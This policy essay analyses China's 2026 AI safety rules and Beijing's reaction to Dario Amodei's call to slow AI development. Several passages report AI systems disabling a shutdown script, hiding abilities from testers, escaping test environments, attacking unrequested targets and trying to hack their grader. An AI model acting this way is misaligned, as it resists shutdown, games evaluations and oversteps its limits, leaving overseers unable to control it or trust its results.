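TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest version, came out on 14 September 2026 and no longer treats loss of control as only a future problem. The committee writes that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns their ability to predict and control it. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last case resembles an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems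 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The framework describes these failures to Chinese companies in more detail than a government would need if it were only pretending to worry about AI. But it is also meant for foreigners. More than half of its pages are an English version, and TC260 presents it as part of China's effort to shape global rules. This makes it less useful as evidence of what officials tell Chinese companies in private.

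The framework also makes development the first priority. TC260 tells the government to tolerate mistakes in new technology and to use "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under supervision. On catastrophic risk, it calls for research into standards that everyone could accept, but it does not set a level of capability at which a lab must stop.

TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers a secure supply. The list supports a more charitable reading of the Geneva talks on AI safety, which is that the Chinese diplomats who complained about chip controls there may have thought the controls were part of the subject. It also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to bring up chips in any future talks, as people who make the bargaining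 claim expect them to do.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more like a declaration of goals. The CAC has preferred to update the framework every September rather than rush into new binding laws.

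China's own officials admit that the testing is incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical center under the CAC, said that China urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. Another official said in the same report that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would do spot checks. If these checks take place, outsiders may learn more about whether Chinese companies follow the framework.

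The government has gone a little further on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing an agent's improper behavior. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. They address a real safety problem, but they cover only the supervision of agents and don't limit how capable the underlying model can be.

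Another official body, the state think tank China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has given loss of control a fairly low priority. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and put loss of control in the "medium-low" group because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The academy still wanted long-term monitoring. Leaks of personal data by chatbots ranked higher because they were already happening. An official who accepted this ranking could sincerely believe in the danger and see no reason to slow a lab down yet.

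### What the labs have promised

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has set the clearest Chinese limits on dangerous capabilities. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. Its "red lines" mark risks the lab considers intolerable. Developers are supposed to suspend work on a model that crosses a red line, or at least not release it.

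In July 2025 the laboratory reported that none of the recent frontier models it had tested had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. Publishing such results makes it easier for others to check the laboratory's reasoning. However, the laboratory is not a regulator and cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba stay within its lines.

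Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company among the original signatories (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The signatories promised to define thresholds for severe risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, this goes further than the measures on chatbots. The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, but Zhipu did not publish one in time.

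Zhipu has since shown some caution. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the company had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone can download the model, though companies can also stage releases for commercial reasons.

Around the beginning of 2025, sixteen companies signed a pledge coordinated by China's AI Industry Alliance. Singer and Sheehan find it similar in many ways to the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that a few weeks later, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan think its claim to government support is credible. The association gives foreign experts someone to talk to, but it does not license models.

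Most evidence that companies keep these promises comes from the companies themselves. Alibaba published a report on how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their output, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, Lee writes. The tests could still make its models safer if DeepSeek acts on the results, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has ever delayed a model because of a bad one.

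Independent tests are less reassuring. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most models in a test of coding assistants lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident shows that Chinese regulation had not prevented the kind of behavior that TC260 warned about a month later. It does not show that Chinese labs are unusually careless, since American models have done similar things.

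Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is much the same division as in the Chinese rules. Companies have good commercial and legal reasons to stop a chatbot from helping a criminal, but less immediate reason to work on loss of control, which no customer or regulator has yet complained about.

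### Chen Yixin and the question of whose control

Hawks can accept that all these rules exist and still reject them as evidence of restraint. They argue that the rules protect the Party's control over information, set no limit on a model's capabilities, and come with censorship that prevents independent scrutiny.

An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports the first part. Chen runs China's civilian intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its new framework, he described six AI risks in the CAC's journal:

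- threats to political security, from rumors and fake videos that hostile forces spread
- more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of sensitive data
- foreign restrictions on technology
- disruption to the way the state governs society
- changes in warfare

Chen did not give loss of control its own heading. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks but, as Martin notes, did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He also complained that other countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security.

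Chen did not want to slow AI down. In Cowhig's English translation (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security the baseline requirement. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he proposed stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and more research into Chinese chips and software. His answer to the threat he saw in American models was for China to catch up and defend itself, not for American labs to slow down.

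Channing Lee, who wrote the article on China's safety debate, uses Chen's essay to contrast that debate with the American one. Americans, Lee argues, mostly weigh safety against speed, debating how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China, Lee sees the main tension as between control and speed. Officials want companies and government offices to adopt AI quickly under the "AI+" plan, but they don't want it to weaken the Party's hold on information, data and public order. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete in technology.

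Lee connects the two aims to different parts of the government. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC mostly focus on control, while the main economic planning agency and the industry ministry push for adoption. The division is not strict; for example, the industry ministry helped write the labelling rules, and the CAC oversees the committee that warns about loss of control. A smaller group of scientists and officials worries about frontier risks, but Lee thinks it has much less authority than the others.

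The distinction helps explain why China regulates chatbots strictly but leaves frontier research mostly alone. A chatbot that says the wrong thing about Xi Jinping can get a company into trouble today. Lee argues that developers therefore worry more about politically sensitive answers than about what future models might be able to do. The distinction also makes Xi's phrase "human control" less clear, and Lee asks, "whose control?" An American scientist may mean that people can shut a model down, while a Chinese security official may also mean that the Party decides what the model can say.

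Still, Chen's essay is weak evidence about the whole government. A minister in charge of spies and political police would naturally begin with threats in those areas, and the CAC published its warning about loss of control one day later. The essay shows what one very powerful ministry cares about most, so Chinese "AI safety" clearly includes protecting the Party, but it may include other goals too.

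The approval measures do not limit how much computing power a lab may use or how capable its models may become. This second part of the hawks' reply is the hardest to answer. Safety advocates can say that the CAC could add such limits later, but at present China's binding rules are poor evidence that its labs would slow down if American labs did.

Beijing probably has the power to make Chinese AI companies slow down. Provincial officials reportedly screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees have handed in their passports because they know things the state might consider secret. A government that can keep a company's engineers from traveling could almost certainly order the company to stop a training run. So far, Beijing has used its control over DeepSeek to protect the company's technology.

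### Censorship and scrutiny

The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, objects to the way China makes its rules. In a July statement, the foundation (2026) said Beijing had silenced journalists, labor advocates and human rights lawyers who challenged harms from AI. It warned Americans not to mistake the lack of visible opposition for public agreement. Critics of AI surveillance have faced reprisals, so the people best placed to expose regulatory failures may be unable to speak.

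Evidence that Chinese companies comply with AI rules is less reliable because China lacks a free press. In a country with one, a former employee might tell a reporter that a company had cheated on its tests, and a court might order the company to release documents. Chinese regulators may catch a company that cheats, but the public can't check their findings. Concordia AI reports that scholars' updated draft of a national AI law included protection for whistleblowers, though the draft was only a proposal.

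Foreigners can examine some Chinese models more easily than American ones. Anyone can download many Chinese models, which is how British and American government testers have studied models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The new framework also describes closed models' safety mechanisms as hard for outsiders to audit, which it treats as a weakness. But downloading a finished model doesn't reveal what happened during training, or which unreleased models a lab is using. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, according to The Straits Times, although Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors.

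Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Party's information controls are part of Chinese AI models, so people in other countries who adopt them may get Beijing's preferred account of events. China's pre-release testing is designed to produce these political answers, and an American who admires the testing has to separate it from that purpose.

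It seems possible for a government to require companies to test whether a model can help design a pathogen without also requiring the model to praise the government. Sheehan thinks Americans should not copy China's approach, much of which conflicts with free speech and limits on state power, but could learn from parts of its technical system.

### Did the rules slow China down?

Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Like Graylin, he thinks they "didn't dramatically slow down innovation" in Chinese AI. Both safety advocates and hawks can cite this view to support their positions.

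Safety advocates can point out that DeepSeek released the model that made it famous well over a year after the approval system began, so mandatory testing and registration evidently did not prevent Chinese companies from catching up. Hawks can reply that these rules burden Chinese labs so little that they don't prove Beijing would accept much heavier ones.

Neither argument is much help in judging what would be lost in a pause, because China's rules were mostly meant to control content rather than to stop capabilities from growing, as a pause would be. No one can know how fast Chinese labs would have advanced without the rules, either. Singer and Sheehan still consider the softened rules "highly burdensome."

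Singer and Sheehan find that the Party tends to tighten control when it is confident in Chinese technology and loosen it when it feels vulnerable. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when China's economy was weak and Washington had just restricted chip sales. The CAC then softened its draft rules, and the government put off a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan reflected the mood in an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

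This history complicates McGuire's plan to push China further behind until it wants limits, because falling behind made Beijing less willing to restrain its own companies. McGuire could answer that an agreement is different because it would restrain the Americans too. But a government afraid of falling behind might loosen the rules on its own labs while welcoming limits on American ones, which is what hawks accuse Beijing of wanting.

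New legislation could be a better test of Beijing's intentions. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. Chen wants laws that cover research and development as well as the use of AI. A law that required labs to show a model was safe before training it further would begin to restrict frontier development itself. If new laws only added security reviews for political content and data, labs could keep making their models more capable as quickly as before.

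## How Beijing answered American calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said they wanted AI development to slow down. If Beijing wants an American slowdown, this was its best chance yet to encourage one. Two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the main proposal, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized it. The episode is the closest so far to a direct test of the orchestration claim, but it is an imperfect test because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, which gave Beijing another reason to object.

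### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

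Amodei asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he does not ask them to stop training models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

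The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify that they comply.

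The steps need not happen in strict order, but China would not have to do anything in the first two. This sequence would suit a Chinese government that wanted American labs to slow down first very well.

The rest of what Amodei wrote about China was much less welcome in Beijing. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026) and to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation. But he accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", ABC News notes.

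In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

### What Beijing said

Chinese officials could have welcomed the slowdown and condemned the chip controls without promising anything about Chinese labs. More boldly, they could have offered talks on matching limits. That would have weakened the common American objection that the Chinese would not pause, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised earlier that month.

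The first response from state media came just after midnight on Monday 14 September, less than two days after the essay. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes three Chinese commentators. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is.

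Later that day the foreign ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ABC News reports that Global Times called Amodei's remarks "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

On Tuesday the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a milder answer when a reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. In Xinhua's account he neither welcomed nor rejected a slowdown, although he could easily have used the question to separate a slowdown from the chip controls.

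Stan also quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay proof of American "technological hegemony in AI". This is probably a mistake. Global Times says the ministry made the statement a few days before the essay came out, in reply to American accusations about distillation.

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was more open to cooperation. He told a defense conference in Beijing on the same Tuesday that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, but he did not ask American labs to slow down either. His remarks fit the bargaining claim fairly well, because a government that wants relief from chip controls has reason to attack the controls and keep the talks going.

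### What Trump said about China's position

President Trump attacked the slowdown for the opposite reason. He called it a "sick conspiracy" and said China would benefit. That Monday, he also boasted on social media that the United States was "leading China, and all others".

Before Xi's visit, however, Trump said that China's position was also to leave AI where it is. If he was right, Beijing was not asking for the slowdown that he said would help it. His description of Beijing's view is weak evidence, because he had an interest in making his own policy look widely shared. But it is still relevant to any argument that cites him on who would benefit from a slowdown.

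Trump also did not seem to treat the slowdown's supporters as agents of China. Altman was reportedly going to attend the state dinner for Xi the following week (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

Xi's call at the White House for AI to remain under human control is compatible with slowing AI development but does not require it. A government can insist that people be able to shut a model down while its labs improve the model as fast as they can.

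### How much the reaction proves

Beijing's criticism counts against the orchestration claim, but only to the extent that a government trying to slow American AI would have answered differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

New odds = old odds × (chance of an attack if the claim is true ÷ chance of an attack if it is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the orchestration claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). They also think Beijing would attack a proposal like Amodei's 50% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. After the attack, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.14, which is a probability of about 12%. If they thought Beijing was 90% likely to attack in either case, the probability would stay at 20%.

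Hawks who accept the orchestration claim therefore need to explain why Beijing would have attacked a slowdown it secretly wanted, and they have three good answers.

One reading is that Beijing objected to the chip controls and not to American restraint. News reports partly support this. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) says the ministry objected to Amodei's call for the United States to curb Chinese AI, and The News International says it objected to the chip restrictions. Most of the complaints in Global Times are also about measures against China.

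Some of the criticism challenged the case for slowing down. Liu suggested that companies exaggerate AI's dangers, though he also said the long-term risks should be taken seriously. Global Times repeated a BBC report that Silicon Valley critics see talk of a slowdown or pause as a marketing ploy, and quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. If Beijing hoped fear would make Americans slow down, it would have little reason to publish arguments in English that the fear is exaggerated.

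Hawks can also argue that Chinese praise would have ruined the proposal, which is plausible given how Republicans reacted when two Chinese scientists joined Senator Sanders's panel. But Beijing could have avoided this by saying nothing, and its criticism undercut the American advocates it was supposedly helping. If Beijing meant to make the plan look tough on China, it did not convince the plan's American opponents. Two days after the ministry spoke, Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

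This answer also makes the orchestration claim hard to test if either praise or criticism from China would have counted as a sign of a plot.

The third answer is that public statements are easy to make, and the foreign ministry has stock phrases for these occasions. Two days before the essay, a reporter asked Guo about an American project in Panama to check the origin of AI equipment and other cargo. Guo replied that AI "bears on the common welfare of all humanity" and criticized "exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 10, 2026* (2026). The ministry's response to Amodei may have been little more than its usual reaction to an American policy aimed at China.

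This is the best of the three answers, because a government can criticize a slowdown in public and secretly support its advocates. But if official statements are weak evidence of what Beijing wants, so is the Chinese ambassador's remark about checking the brakes, which hawks cite.

Beijing's reaction does not disprove the claim that a slowdown would benefit China. Chinese officials may have misjudged their own interests, or thought the chip controls would hurt China more than the slowdown would help it.

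### Why Chinese critics saw containment

Amodei said much that his Chinese critics could use against him. Global Times quotes his prediction that the measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he called the period when AI matters most geopolitically. He also wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Shultz reports that after publishing the essay, Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

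His company, Anthropic, had already made much the same argument in its scenarios for 2028. It said the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls. It thought this would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted to talk about safety from a position China could not challenge.

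But containment does not explain the whole proposal. If Amodei had wanted only to hold China back, he could have asked for tighter export controls and left American labs alone, as hawks usually do. Slowing American labs makes it easier for China to catch up. Xiao's commercial explanation is also incomplete. Restrictions on Chinese companies would protect Anthropic from competition, but outside evaluators and limits on progress would constrain Anthropic too. Those constraints might still suit a company that is ahead, which is roughly Karpf's worry. An American critic of the industry and a Chinese scholar could both suspect Anthropic's motives without either getting the idea from the other.

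Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials and state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a viral blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published in Chinese on 13 September. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He reasoned that delaying his company's training would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

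Liu reasons much like the Americans who say a slowdown is pointless because China would not stop. He also wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is one engineer and does not speak for the government. But his post, in which he admits leaving something out because of the censors, suggests that some people in Chinese labs sincerely hold the views that state media express.

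That same weekend, at a BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI and promised that China would set up an open-source community for the group, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Pacing AI development globally would be harder if many countries had capable models that anyone could modify. The initiative was surely planned before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reply. Still, Xi was offering other countries faster access to AI when the orchestration claim might lead one to expect him to advertise restraint.

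### What would settle it

Better evidence would come from Beijing's answer to a proposal that leaves out chip controls, and from what influential people in China say to each other in Chinese. The table lists the answers one would expect from Beijing under each of three possible aims.

| What Beijing wants | Its answer to a proposal without chip controls | What Chinese officials and advisers say in Chinese |
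|---|---|---|
| An American slowdown without chip controls | A public welcome | An American slowdown would be a chance to catch up |
| An American slowdown that nobody connects to China | Silence or criticism, with secret support | Little in print, but the same hope in private |
| No slowdown on American terms | Criticism, or demands for guarantees | Talk of a slowdown is another way to contain China |

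If Beijing also attacked Amodei's next proposal, it would still be unclear which part it disliked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines American legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei praises the new channel for reporting AI incidents to China but still wants Washington to keep "holding the line on export controls". He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

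The Chinese evidence from the autumn mostly fits the last row. In his September essay for domestic readers, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did not describe an American slowdown as an opportunity. Gao Wen, the government adviser who said development was paramount, answered the American calls directly in December.

Gao's remark is the more useful of the two because it addresses the slowdown, not just chips. It makes it less likely that Beijing would have welcomed Amodei's plan without the export controls. But he was speaking in public, and other advisers are much more cautious. None of this evidence can rule out the second row. Only internal documents, defectors or investigators could show secret support, and no such evidence has become public.

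American officials could also ask Beijing directly, as the Center for American Progress suggested, without offering to relax chip controls or threatening to tighten them. If Chinese negotiators said yes but refused any limit on their own labs, hawks would have much better evidence than they have now.

### The same plan, accused of helping and hurting China

Within a few days, Trump and Leavy had said the slowdown would benefit China, and Global Times had called it an attempt to contain China. Both descriptions could be right about part of the plan, because Trump was reacting to the proposal to slow American labs and the Chinese critics mainly to the proposal to slow Chinese ones.

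The size of the American lead depends heavily on whether the American slowdown, the chip controls or both take effect. Suppose the lead is eight months and American labs spend a year at three-quarters of their normal speed. If China continues at its normal speed, the lead shrinks to five months. If chip controls cut China to half speed during the same year, the lead grows to 11 months. If the controls have that effect and American labs do not slow down, it grows to 14 months.

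Half speed is only an assumption, though Moonshot expects its own releases to slow to roughly that pace if it loses its overseas computing power. By December, Washington had restricted the rented computing power that Amodei wanted to deny Chinese companies, but it had not made American labs slow down. So far, American policy fits the Chinese complaint about the plan better than it fits Trump's complaint.
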